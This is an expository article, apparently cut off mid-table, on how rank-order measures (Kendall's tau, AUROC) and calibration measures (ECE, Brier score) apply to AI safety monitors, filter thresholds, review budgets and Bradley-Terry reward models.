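# Rank Agreement and Calibrated Values in the Measurement of AI Alignment

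## Order, distance and probability in a score

AI developers and safety researchers attach numbers to what language models do. A reward model, usually trained on human comparisons, scores the quality of each answer. A safety classifier scores how dangerous a request is, and a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, produces a similar score. A judge is a language model that grades the outputs of other models. Forecasters, human or machine, state how likely an event is. These numbers can agree with reality in two separate ways, in order and in value. Rank agreement is the degree to which two signals put the same items in the same order, regardless of the numbers they assign. A signal is calibrated if its values match how often things happen, so that about 10% of the items it gives a 10% probability turn out positive. Many signals in AI safety order items fairly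 well but misstate how likely or how frequent something is.

For example, five transcripts of conversations with a chatbot might have true probabilities of harm of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. (A probability of 0.30 means that 30% of transcripts like that one are harmful.) Suppose a monitoring signal scores each transcript with the square of its true probability, giving 0.0004, 0.0025, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36. These scores put the transcripts in the correct order, so someone who wants to start with the transcript most likely to be harmful can rely on them. But adding up the scores to estimate the number of harmful transcripts gives about 0.46, when the expected number, the sum of the true probabilities, is 1.07.

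### What a number can carry

Psychologists faced a version of this problem long before anyone scored AI models. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years considering whether human sensation can be measured, and its members ended up disagreeing mainly about the meaning of "measurement". In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed asking which changes to the numbers would leave them as useful as before. The more such changes there are, the less information the numbers contain.

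Nominal scales, such as the numbers on football shirts, are at the bottom of the resulting hierarchy because they only label things. An ordinal scale, such as Stevens's example of the hardness of minerals, also puts them in order. It stays valid under any increasing transformation, meaning any change to the scores that keeps their order. Squaring, cubing, taking logarithms and dividing by 100 all do this for positive numbers. On an interval scale, such as Centigrade or Fahrenheit, the gaps between scores are also comparable, so the only changes allowed are multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a fixed zero, so it allows only multiplication by a positive constant.

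A probability carries more information than any of these, because it has to match a frequency and so can't be rescaled without changing its meaning. For example, halving all five true probabilities preserves every ratio between them but lowers the expected number of harmful transcripts to about 0.54.

| What the numbers carry | Changes that do no damage | What one may then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Any increasing transformation | The fifth transcript is more likely to be harmful than the fourth |
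| Comparable gaps | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | The step from the fourth to the fifth is 1.5 times the step from the third to the fourth |
| Comparable ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | The fifth is twice as likely to be harmful as the fourth |
| Probability | None | Of 100 transcripts like the fifth, about 60 are harmful |

The squared signal supports only the top row. Its values put the fifth transcript 3.4 times as far from the fourth as the fourth is from the third, and they make the fifth look four times as likely to be harmful as the fourth.

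This problem usually appears when scores are averaged. Suppose one chatbot produced the transcript with probability 0.30, and another produced those with 0.02, 0.05 and 0.60. The first chatbot has the higher average probability of harm, 0.30 against 0.22. On the squared signal it has the lower average, 0.09 against 0.12, even though the signal orders every pair of transcripts correctly. Stevens warned that means and standard deviations on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal. The transcript in the middle of the list, however, stays in the middle under any increasing transformation.

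Statisticians have never agreed on how strictly to apply Stevens's scheme. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates its principle that, if inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, one should use only statistics that do not depend on the choice between them. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that people who use Stevens's terms today pass over the classical criticisms of the scheme and several decades of work in data analysis. Stevens himself was not very strict about it, and granted that "illegal" averages often lead to fruitful results. One can still use the test without settling the dispute, by replacing the scores with their squares, repeating the calculation and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

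### Measures of order

The simplest measure of rank agreement is pairwise accuracy, the share of item pairs that two signals put in the same order. Five transcripts make ten pairs. The squared signal puts all ten in the same order as the true probabilities, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%.

Kendall (1938), in *A new measure of rank correlation*, proposed a coefficient for two rankings of the same objects that rests on the same count. With c pairs in agreement (concordant) and d pairs in disagreement (discordant), Kendall's tau is

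τ = (c − d) / (c + d).

Kendall's tau runs from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones, and without ties it equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. The squared signal has a tau of 1. A signal that swapped the two most dangerous transcripts would order nine of the ten pairs correctly, for a tau of 0.8.

Spearman's rho replaces each score with its rank and then computes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. Swapping the top two transcripts gives a rho of 0.9. Rho falls more than tau when transcripts move a long way in the ranking. If the safest and the most dangerous transcript trade places, tau falls to −0.4 and rho to −0.6. Stevens noted that rho still depends on an assumption about distance, because it treats the steps between successive ranks as equal. These distances are between ranks, however, and the original scores no longer play any part.

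An increasing transformation therefore cannot change tau or rho. Squaring changes 0.30 and 0.60 to 0.09 and 0.36, but the order of every pair stays the same, and so does every rank. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall tau metric* notes that tau and rho share this property and Pearson's correlation lacks it. Pearson's correlation between the five true probabilities and their squares is 0.97.

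The guarantee holds only if the transformation is strictly increasing. Rounding the squared scores to two decimals ties the two safest transcripts at 0.00, and tie-corrected tau drops to 0.95. Signals with many values at 0.00 or 1.00 lose order in this way even when the underlying computation ranked the items correctly.

In practice nobody knows the true probability that a transcript is harmful, only whether it has been labeled harmful or harmless. With such labels, the usual measure of order is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of positive items that the signal flags (the sensitivity) against the share of negative items that it flags (the false-positive rate). Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain that the area is the chance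 that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect order gives 1.

In their example, a doctor rated 109 brain scans from 1 (definitely normal) to 5 (definitely abnormal). Of these patients, 51 were ill and 58 were not, which makes 2,958 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. Each pair counts 1 if the ill patient got the higher rating, one half for a tie and 0 otherwise. The total is 2,642, and dividing it by 2,958 gives an AUROC of 0.893. The doctor rated each scan separately, and the calculation derives the comparisons from those ratings. The AUROC would be the same if the five ratings had been 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25.

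Suppose that, of the five transcripts, the two with probabilities 0.10 and 0.60 turn out to be harmful. There are six pairs of one harmful and one harmless transcript. The signal ranks the harmful transcript higher in all but one, where the harmful transcript has probability 0.10 and the harmless one 0.30. The AUROC is therefore 0.83, whether the signal is the true probabilities or their squares. A signal can order the probabilities perfectly and still have an AUROC well below 1, because outcomes are partly chance.

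### Errors at the top of the list

Tau, rho and AUROC all average over the whole list. Tau is 0.8 and rho is 0.9 whether a signal swaps the two safest transcripts or the two most dangerous. Swapping the safest two doesn't affect someone with time to read only one transcript, but swapping the most dangerous two leads them to read the one with a 30% chance of harm instead of the one with a 60% chance.

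The effect grows when harm is rare. Imagine 10,000 transcripts of which 100 are harmful, and two signals that sort them:

- Signal A puts 99 harmless transcripts at the very top, then all 100 harmful ones, then the remaining 9,801 harmless ones.
- Signal B puts 99 of the harmful transcripts at the very top, then all 9,900 harmless ones, and the last harmful transcript at the very bottom.

Signal A ranks 99 harmless transcripts above all 100 harmful ones. Each harmful transcript therefore outranks 9,801 of the 9,900 harmless ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.99. Signal B ranks 99 harmful transcripts above every harmless one and the remaining harmful transcript last, which also gives an AUROC of 0.99. A team that reads the 99 top-ranked transcripts finds 99 harmful ones with signal B and none with signal A. If the team reads 199, it finds all 100 with signal A and still only 99 with signal B.

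Two quite different tests can thus have the same AUROC, which *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) lists as a standing criticism of the measure. A common response is a partial AUROC, which counts only the part of the curve with few false positives. *FairPOT* (2025) likewise notes that good separation overall need not mean good separation within a particular range of scores, and defines a partial area over the highest-scoring items. Its example is a screening programme for a disease that 3% of people have, in which doctors look only at the riskiest tenth of patients. There is some evidence that the problem gets worse when positive cases are rarer. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compared measures for programs that predict missing connections in a network, and found that AUROC agreed much less with performance at the top of the list when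 the test data were imbalanced.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, defend the AUROC. They see no grounds for calling it misleading when positives are rare, since it is meant to measure how well a model separates positives from negatives, not how useful the model is. They reject the partial AUROC because it can't be read simply as the probability of ranking a positive case above a negative one, and because the cut-off it needs has no basis in the consequences of the decision.

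They are right about what the AUROC means, and the example of signals A and B is consistent with their account. A reader would be wrong, though, to take an AUROC of 0.99 as a guarantee about the first 99 transcripts. A team that can read only a fixed number of transcripts hardly needs a partial area either. It can count the harmful transcripts among the first 99 in labelled data and publish that number next to the AUROC.

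### Calibration and how to measure it

None of these measures would notice that the squared signal expects 0.46 harmful transcripts where there should be 1.07. For that one has to compare scores with frequencies. In 1982 Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, put the idea in terms of a weather forecaster: take all the days on which the forecast was 30%, and check that it rained on about 30% of them. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, write the same condition for a classifier with output f(X) and outcome Y as

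P(Y = positive | f(X) = s) = s, for every score s.

An 80% chance of rain may have been a good forecast even if the day stayed dry, so a test of calibration needs many forecasts, which weather forecasters had early on. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into ten bands. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from programmes in the United States that forecasters can give such probabilities reliably.

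A reliability diagram plots such a table, with the average score in each band on the horizontal axis and the share of items that turned out positive on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated signal lie along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal mean the scores were too low.

To illustrate this, we scale the running example up to 1,000 transcripts, 200 of each kind, and assume that the harmful ones occur in exactly the expected numbers. We then compare the squared signal with a flattened signal, which keeps the order but moves all the scores towards the middle.

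| True share harmful | Harmful out of 200 | Squared signal | Gap | Flattened signal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 | 0.0004 | 0.020 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 10 | 0.0025 | 0.048 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 0.01 | 0.090 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 60 | 0.09 | 0.210 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 120 | 0.36 | 0.240 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of items in each band:

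ECE = Σ (items in band / all items) × |share positive in band − average score in band|.

All the bands here are the same size, so the ECE is the plain average. It is 0.121 for the squared signal and 0.120 for the flattened one, so the two are about equally bad by this measure.

The two signals differ in calibration on average, also called calibration-in-the-large, which compares the mean score with the overall share of positives, here 214 in 1,000, or 0.214. The flattened signal has a mean of exactly 0.214 because its overestimates for safe transcripts cancel its underestimates for dangerous ones. The squared signal has a mean of 0.093. The flattened signal can therefore be used as it is to estimate the total number of harmful transcripts, while the squared signal underestimates it by more than half. Neither is reliable for estimating how dangerous the worst group is, since both give a value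 near 0.35 when the true value is 0.60.

The ECE also depends on how one draws the bands, even when the signal stays the same. If the bands are 0.2 wide, with 0.20 falling in the upper band, the flattened signal's ECE drops from 0.12 to 0.08 because some of the errors cancel inside a band. It drops to zero if all the scores go into one band. For this reason, Silva Filho and colleagues advise reporting the ECE together with other measures, including the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome and reflects both order and calibration.

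Expected calibration error (ECE) is an average, so it can hide a large error in one band of scores. In a small worked example, 30 items fall into five bands and the ECE is 0.187. One band has seven items with an average score of 0.77, but only two of them are positive, a gap of 0.48. Some researchers therefore also report the largest gap, though it varies widely between samples when a band has so few items. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a suggested minimum of 200 positive and 200 negative cases for a precise calibration curve. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 conversations, finding 200 positive cases means labelling about two million randomly chosen conversations.

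"Calibration error" can refer to different measures in machine-learning papers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) applies the ECE to a network's confidence in the answer it chose, and many later papers do the same. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that calibrating only this confidence is a weaker requirement when there are more than two possible answers, because it ignores the probabilities of the answers the network did not choose.

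### Each property without the other

The squared signal shows that a score can order cases perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. The AUROC on the 1,000 transcripts is 0.835 for the true probabilities, the squared signal and the flattened signal, so it cannot distinguish the three. In medicine, the ADNEX model, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, had an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women but underestimated the risk, as there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Van Calster and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that if all of ADNEX's probabilities were divided by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would be told that she does not need advanced surgery.

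A score can also be perfectly calibrated without any ability to separate harmful transcripts from harmless ones. If all 1,000 transcripts receive the score 0.214, they fall into one band. The ECE is zero because 21.4% of them are harmful, but the AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Dawid made the same point about a forecaster who always announces the long-run frequency of rain and is therefore well calibrated. One way to expose such a forecaster is to check calibration on subsets chosen before seeing the outcomes, such as the days that follow a rainy day. In the most dangerous group of transcripts, the constant score is still 0.214, while the harmful share is 0.60.

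Most real signals fall between these extremes, and one signal can rank cases slightly better than another while its values are much less accurate. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes two models of ten-year heart risk that researchers tested on two million British patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated. NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776, so anyone choosing by AUROC alone would have picked it, but it overestimated risk. At the customary threshold of 20%, doctors using QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and doctors using NICE Framingham would select 206.

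One fault is also easier to repair than the other. A signal with good order and wrong values needs only recalibration, which means fitting a corrected scale on labelled items. Taking the square root of the squared signal restores all five true probabilities. No such correction exists for the constant signal, because any function of 0.214 gives every transcript the same number.

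## Which decisions need only an order and which need true values

Recalibrating a signal takes labelled outcomes, which are hard to collect when harm is rare, and some decisions would be the same without it. A team with time to read 50 of 1,000 transcripts will read the 50 with the highest scores, and squaring the scores or taking their logarithms doesn't change which 50 those are. But if the team then has to decide whether 50 is enough, it may reach a different answer using the squared scores than using the true probabilities.

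### Filling a fixed number of places

Public agencies have the reading team's problem when they have more people in need than staff to see them. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) study agencies that can screen only a fixed share of the population, such as an employment office looking for people at risk of long-term unemployment. They prove that the best policy is to rank people by their probability of belonging to the worst-off group and screen from the top until the places run out, so the agency needs only the order of those probabilities.

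The reading team doesn't need a complete order. If the 50 most dangerous transcripts fill the first 50 places in any order, the team still reads all of them. *Causal Scoring* (Fernández-Loría and Loría, 2022) makes this point about treatments such as advertisements and medicines. A score can badly misestimate how much each person responds, and even rank some people in the wrong order, but still pick out the k people who respond most.

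Order is not enough when some cases use more of the budget than others. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) makes this point about targeted marketing. Suppose a reviewer has one hour. One transcript has a 0.60 probability of harm and takes the whole hour, while three others have a probability of 0.30 each and take 20 minutes each. The three short ones contain 0.90 harmful transcripts on average, so the reviewer should read those. The squared signal puts the transcripts in the correct order, but it gives 0.36 for the long one and a total of 0.27 for the three short ones, so a reviewer who relies on it would wrongly choose the long one.

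### A cut-off set on harmless cases

A filter in front of a chatbot has to judge each request as it arrives, so it cannot pick the top 50 from a finished list. Developers often fix the false-positive rate instead. To set it at 1%, they score a sample of requests known to be harmless and choose the cut-off that only 1% of the sample exceeds. Squaring all the scores squares the cut-off too, so the filter flags the same requests. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, therefore accept uncalibrated scores, provided that a higher score means a higher probability of being positive.

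The sample does have to be large enough, and developers have to allow for chance. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets and in each one chose the cut-off that at most 5% of the harmless cases exceeded. The true false-positive rate came out above 5% about half the time. Their remedy is to set aside n harmless cases that played no part in training, sort their scores from low to high, and use the k-th score as the cut-off, where k is the smallest number that satisfies

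Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) · (1 − α)^j · α^(n − j) ≤ δ.

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n, α is the highest acceptable false-positive rate, and δ is the highest risk of exceeding α that the developer will tolerate. The left side is the chance that k or more of the n scores lie below the ideal cut-off, which flags exactly a share α of harmless cases. When that happens, the chosen cut-off is too low.

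With 1,000 harmless cases, a target of 1% and a 5% tolerated risk, k is 996, so the developer picks a cut-off that flags four of the 1,000 cases, not the ten that would make up 1%. With fewer than 299 cases, no cut-off taken from the sample gives this assurance, because even the highest score has more than a 5% chance of being too low to meet the target.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tried a related method on email filtering. They asked two older chat models for the probability that an email was phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 returned only 11 different values. A cut-off chosen to flag 1% of legitimate emails in the validation data flagged 4.0% of them in the test. Two standard recalibration methods changed none of these decisions, because the cut-off still fell between the same two neighbouring values. When the researchers set the cut-off on a separate sample of 2,000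 legitimate emails, the share of legitimate emails flagged fell to 0.8%, but the share of malicious or unwanted emails caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, which returned ten different values, the share caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, and Bista and colleagues say they would reject GPT-4o for this use. Scores with so many ties don't rank emails finely enough to support a strict cut-off.

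The harmless sample also has to stay representative. Bista and colleagues trained BERT, a smaller language model, for the task and set its cut-off to flag 1% of the legitimate emails in one collection. The same cut-off flagged 2.1% of the legitimate emails in another. If a developer's user base changes, the number of false alarms could double even if the monitor and the amount of harm stay the same.

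The 1% target still has to be justified by how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss and by how rare harmful requests are. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) contrasts the fixed-rate approach with one that derives the threshold from how bad each kind of error is. Only the fixed-rate approach can cap the false-positive rate with high probability, and it doesn't require anyone to say how bad each kind of error is.

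### Acting when expected harm exceeds cost

Let p be the probability that a transcript is harmful, C_FP the cost of flagging a harmless transcript and C_FN the cost of missing a harmful one. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_FP, and not flagging has an expected cost of p · C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

p · C_FN > (1 − p) · C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

This assumes that correct decisions carry no loss. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general version, which counts only the loss from each error beyond that of the correct decision. Elkan also notes that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, because the threshold probability of fraud can be far below one half. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048.

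Of the five transcripts with probabilities 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, the last four are above this threshold. Only two of the squared scores, 0.09 and 0.36, are above it.

| Policy | Transcripts flagged | Expected cost of false alarms | Expected cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on true probabilities | 4 | 2.95 | 0.40 | 3.35 |
| Threshold on squared scores | 2 | 1.10 | 3.40 | 4.50 |
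| Flag everything, no signal | 5 | 3.93 | 0 | 3.93 |

Used this way, a signal that orders every pair correctly does worse than having no signal at all.

A cut-off of about 0.0023, which is 0.048 squared, would flag the right four, so one could blame the cut-off. Elkan similarly advises finding the cut-off by experiment for naive Bayes classifiers, simple models whose scores tend to be in the right order but too close to 0 or 1. That experiment needs outcomes, though. When the number of places is fixed, one can go down the list until they are filled, but Fernández-Loría and Loría concede that the right cut-off may be unclear when the requirement is a fixed quantity. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that finding the best cut-off for a badly calibrated signal amounts to recalibrating it.

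If the costs are the same for every case, the recalibration only has to be accurate near the cut-off. A transcript with a true probability of 0.30 and a score of 0.90 gets the same treatment as one with a score of 0.30. This no longer holds when the costs vary. In Elkan's example of credit card payments, refusing a legitimate payment costs $20, refusing a fraudulent one gains $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2%. The same comparison then gives a threshold of about 15% for a $100 payment and 4% for a $1,000 payment. At a 10% probability of fraud, the bank should approve the small payment and refuse the large one, so it needs accurate probabilities over a wide range.

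People usually guess how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the threshold is 0.091 and three of the five transcripts are above it. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is just under 0.02 and all five are above it. Flores and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating a signal over the whole range of plausible ratios. They show that the Brier score already does something like this, since it weights every threshold from 0 to 1 equally, and they propose a version that covers only thresholds someone might use.

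### Totals, trade-offs and budgets

Estimating the number of harmful transcripts requires probabilities that are calibrated on average. A ranking isn't enough, because if a new version of a chatbot halves every transcript's probability of harm, the expected number of harmful transcripts also halves while the ranking stays the same.

A signal that is calibrated on average for one mix of cases may also not be calibrated for another. The flattened signal's errors cancel over the 1,000 transcripts, but if a month has only the two safest kinds, with 200 transcripts of each, the signal predicts 54 harmful transcripts when the expected number is 14.

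Weighing gains against losses requires scores in which equal gaps represent equal differences in quality. Suppose an update changes a chatbot's answers to ten common questions, each of which has a quality of 10. Nine answers improve to 11 and one drops to 0. The gains add up to 9 and the loss is 10, so the update does slightly more harm than good. If the developer's scores are the squares of these values, the gains add up to 189 and the loss is 100, so the update looks like a clear success. Weighing different kinds of harm against each other, such as a privacy leak and bad medical advice, also requires putting them on the same scale.

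The same difficulty arises between people. Suppose two users prefer answer A by 0.1 each, and a third prefers answer B by 0.9. Their rankings favour A by two to one, but B has the higher average value. A voting rule that receives only rankings can't distinguish a strong preference from a near tie. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) draws on results from voting theory showing that, in the worst case, the average value of such a rule's choice falls short of the best available by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of options.

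Ranking transcripts by risk is enough to spend a fixed reading budget well, so it is easy to overlook that setting the size of the budget requires true probabilities. Suppose reading a transcript costs 4 and catching a harmful one is worth 20. Reading is then worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 0.20. Of the 1,000 transcripts, the 400 in the two most dangerous groups qualify. Reading them costs 1,600 and catches 180 harmful ones, worth 3,600, for a net gain of 2,000. The squared signal puts only the top group above 0.20, so a manager who relied on it would pay for only 200 readings, for a net gain of 1,600.

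*The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) also finds that probabilities matter, in this case for an agency that can either help people directly or first screen them to learn who needs help. One more screening is worth 1 − q places of direct help, where q is the probability of need at the cut-off for direct help. A screening is therefore worth 0.1 places when q is 0.9 and 0.7 places when q is 0.3. Two agencies that rank people identically could need quite different budgets if their values of q differ.

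An agency can also spend money on improving the predictor. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare the benefits of screening slightly more people and making slightly better predictions. In their model, screening more people usually finds more of the worst-off than improving predictions does when the predictor explains between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes and there are no more places than people in the target group. The agency still has to compare the relative benefits of the two options with their relative costs.

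### The optimizer's curse

People who pick the option with the highest score tend to quote that score as its value. Suppose option A is worth 10 and option B is worth 9, and a test of each is independently and equally likely to score it 2 too high or 2 too low. The four possible pairs of scores are then equally likely.

| Score of A | Score of B | Choice | Score quoted | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
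| 12 | 11 | A | 12 | 10 |
| 12 | 7 | A | 12 | 10 |
| 8 | 11 | B | 11 | 9 |
| 8 | 7 | A | 8 | 10 |

The quoted score averages 10.75, but the true value of the chosen option averages 9.75. Even in the three of four cases where the choice is right, the quoted score averages 10.67 for an option whose true value is 10.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their original example, reprinted in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, or 1.54 with ten options. Making the options differ in value reduces the overestimate but does not remove it. With options worth −1, 0 and 1, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, but its estimate is 0.54 too high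 on average. These figures come from *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), published after Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed out an error in the original simulation. The 2006 article had put the overestimate at 0.22.

If each estimate is right on average, the winning option's score can't underestimate its true value on average. The winner scores at least as high as the truly best option, and its true value is at most that option's true value. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the error in the truly best option's score, which averages zero.

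The tests in the example are unbiased, since repeated tests of option A would average 10, but they are not calibrated, because an option that scores 12 is worth 10. Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation of how good such options usually are, which moves extreme scores toward that expectation. Ben-Haim notes that this removes the optimizer's curse but requires someone to supply the prior.

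The winner's curse does no damage if the chooser only wants the best option. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that a decision-maker who picks the truly best treatment in an experiment has no regret in the technical sense, whatever value they assign to it. The curse matters when they use that value to forecast results or to decide whether the treatment is worth its price. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined a sample of 55 papers on data-driven decisions in *Management Science*, and all but two valued their chosen policy in a way that is susceptible to the curse.

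Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a small set of test questions. To measure how much this selection inflated the scores, they also tested the results on 600 questions not used for selection. The final score exceeded accuracy on these separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. More cautious rules for accepting a rewrite did not beat the simple rule over whole runs, so the inflated scores were a bigger problem for reporting progress than for choosing which version to keep. Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

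### Whether a ranking is enough in practice

| Decision | What the scores must get right | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top 50 of 1,000 | Which cases belong in the top 50 | Choosing the signal by its AUROC over the whole list |
| Flag 1% of harmless cases | Order, plus a current sample of harmless cases | Keeping the cut-off when the users change |
| Act when expected harm exceeds cost | Probabilities near the threshold, or everywhere if costs vary | Comparing a raw score with 0.048 |
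| Estimate a total or a rate | The average, for the mix of cases in question | Adding up scores that only have the right order |
| Trade one harm against another | Gaps, on a common scale | Averaging ranks or raw scores |
| Set a review budget | Probabilities around the last place, plus costs | Treating existing capacity as the right amount |
| State the value of the chosen option | A fresh measurement or a corrected estimate | Quoting the winning score |

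Fernández-Loría and Provost make the strongest case that practitioners worry too much about true values. They compare two models that predict how much an intervention will help a person, when the true effect is positive. One model gets the size badly wrong but correctly predicts a positive effect, while the other is closer to the true value but predicts an effect just below zero. The less accurate model leads to the better decision. They argue that firms can often do just as well with a substitute that is easier to predict. For example, a firm might target advertisements using the chance that a customer buys, instead of estimating how much an advertisement changes that chance. Fernández-Loría and Loría add that a model built to get the order right can produce a better order than one built to estimate effects.

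I think this argument is right about the accuracy of estimates in general, but it relies on a known zero point. Fernández-Loría and Provost describe the decision as ranking "treat" against "don't treat", which works because both options have a value on the same scale. A monitoring signal ranks transcripts against each other but doesn't score the option of leaving one unread. To place that option in the ranking, a team needs to know how bad each kind of error is and what the true probability is around the cut-off.

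Flores and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They think people more typically decide each case separately, without knowing the exact threshold in advance, and they recommend measures such as the Brier score. With the help of a language model, they reviewed 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two, and AUROC was the most common at the third, which covers health. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score. The review is good evidence that researchers rarely check values, but it doesn't show how many real decisions depend on them.

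Most decisions probably need only an order, because a reviewer chooses the next transcript far more often than a manager sets the budget. But the few decisions about budgets and thresholds, which need true values, have a large effect on how much harm a team finds. In the budget example above, the squared signal ranks all five groups correctly, but a manager who sets the budget by its values leaves unread 60 harmful transcripts that were worth the cost of finding.

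## Reward models trained on comparisons, and picking the best of several answers

Choosing the best of several answers to a question requires only ranking them, and developers often use a reward model to do this. They train most reward models on comparisons, in which a person or another language model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Nobody scores the answers directly. The reward model's scores come from a statistical model of how people choose, which constrains the order of the scores much more tightly than their values.

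### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams from their matches. It gives each answer a positive strength u and assumes that answer A beats answer B with probability

P(A beats B) = u_A / (u_A + u_B).

A reward model outputs the logarithm of the strength, r = log u. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by u_A then gives

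P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 0 predicts that 50% of annotators prefer A, a gap of 1 predicts 73%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%.

Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. Multiplying the probabilities of all the choices, taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives the loss

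L = −Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where x is the prompt, y_w the answer the annotator preferred and y_l the other one. A gap of 3 in the right direction adds 0.05 to the loss, and a gap of 3 in the wrong direction adds 3.05. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, applied to reward differences.

### What the comparisons leave open

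Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the gaps between scores, so the loss stays the same. Annotators normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the added constant can differ between prompts. If the best answer to one prompt scores 7 and the best answer to another scores 2, the first isn't necessarily better. There is also no particular score that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue for also having annotators compare answers to different prompts, which would fix these constants relative to one another.

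Multiplying all scores by 3 changes the loss, because it turns a predicted 73% into 95%. The only evidence about the right scale is how often annotators disagree. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer A to B, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(73/27), or about 1. If all 100 prefer A, A still ranks above B, but the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap is best.

Annotators usually compare each pair of answers only once. Sun and colleagues note that a public chatbot leaderboard used 1.7 million comparisons to score 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model, while a reward model's training data often has just one comparison for every two answers. For any single pair, widening the gap between the preferred answer's score and the rejected answer's score always lowers the loss. The gaps stay finite mainly because the network gives similar answers similar scores, and annotators disagree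 about some of those answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) adds that a preference label doesn't show why an answer won, so the model has to rely on patterns in similar training samples. The score gap between two particular answers is therefore mostly extrapolated from other pairs.

The gap also depends on the assumed curve. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by supposing that each answer has a true reward, that each annotator perceives it with some personal bias, and that the difference between the biases on two answers follows a logistic distribution. If the difference follows a normal distribution instead, the result is an older model by Thurstone, with a slightly different curve. The two curves imply different distances for the same shares of annotators:

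| Share preferring the better answer | Gap, logistic curve | Gap, normal curve | Normal gap, rescaled so that 73% gives 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
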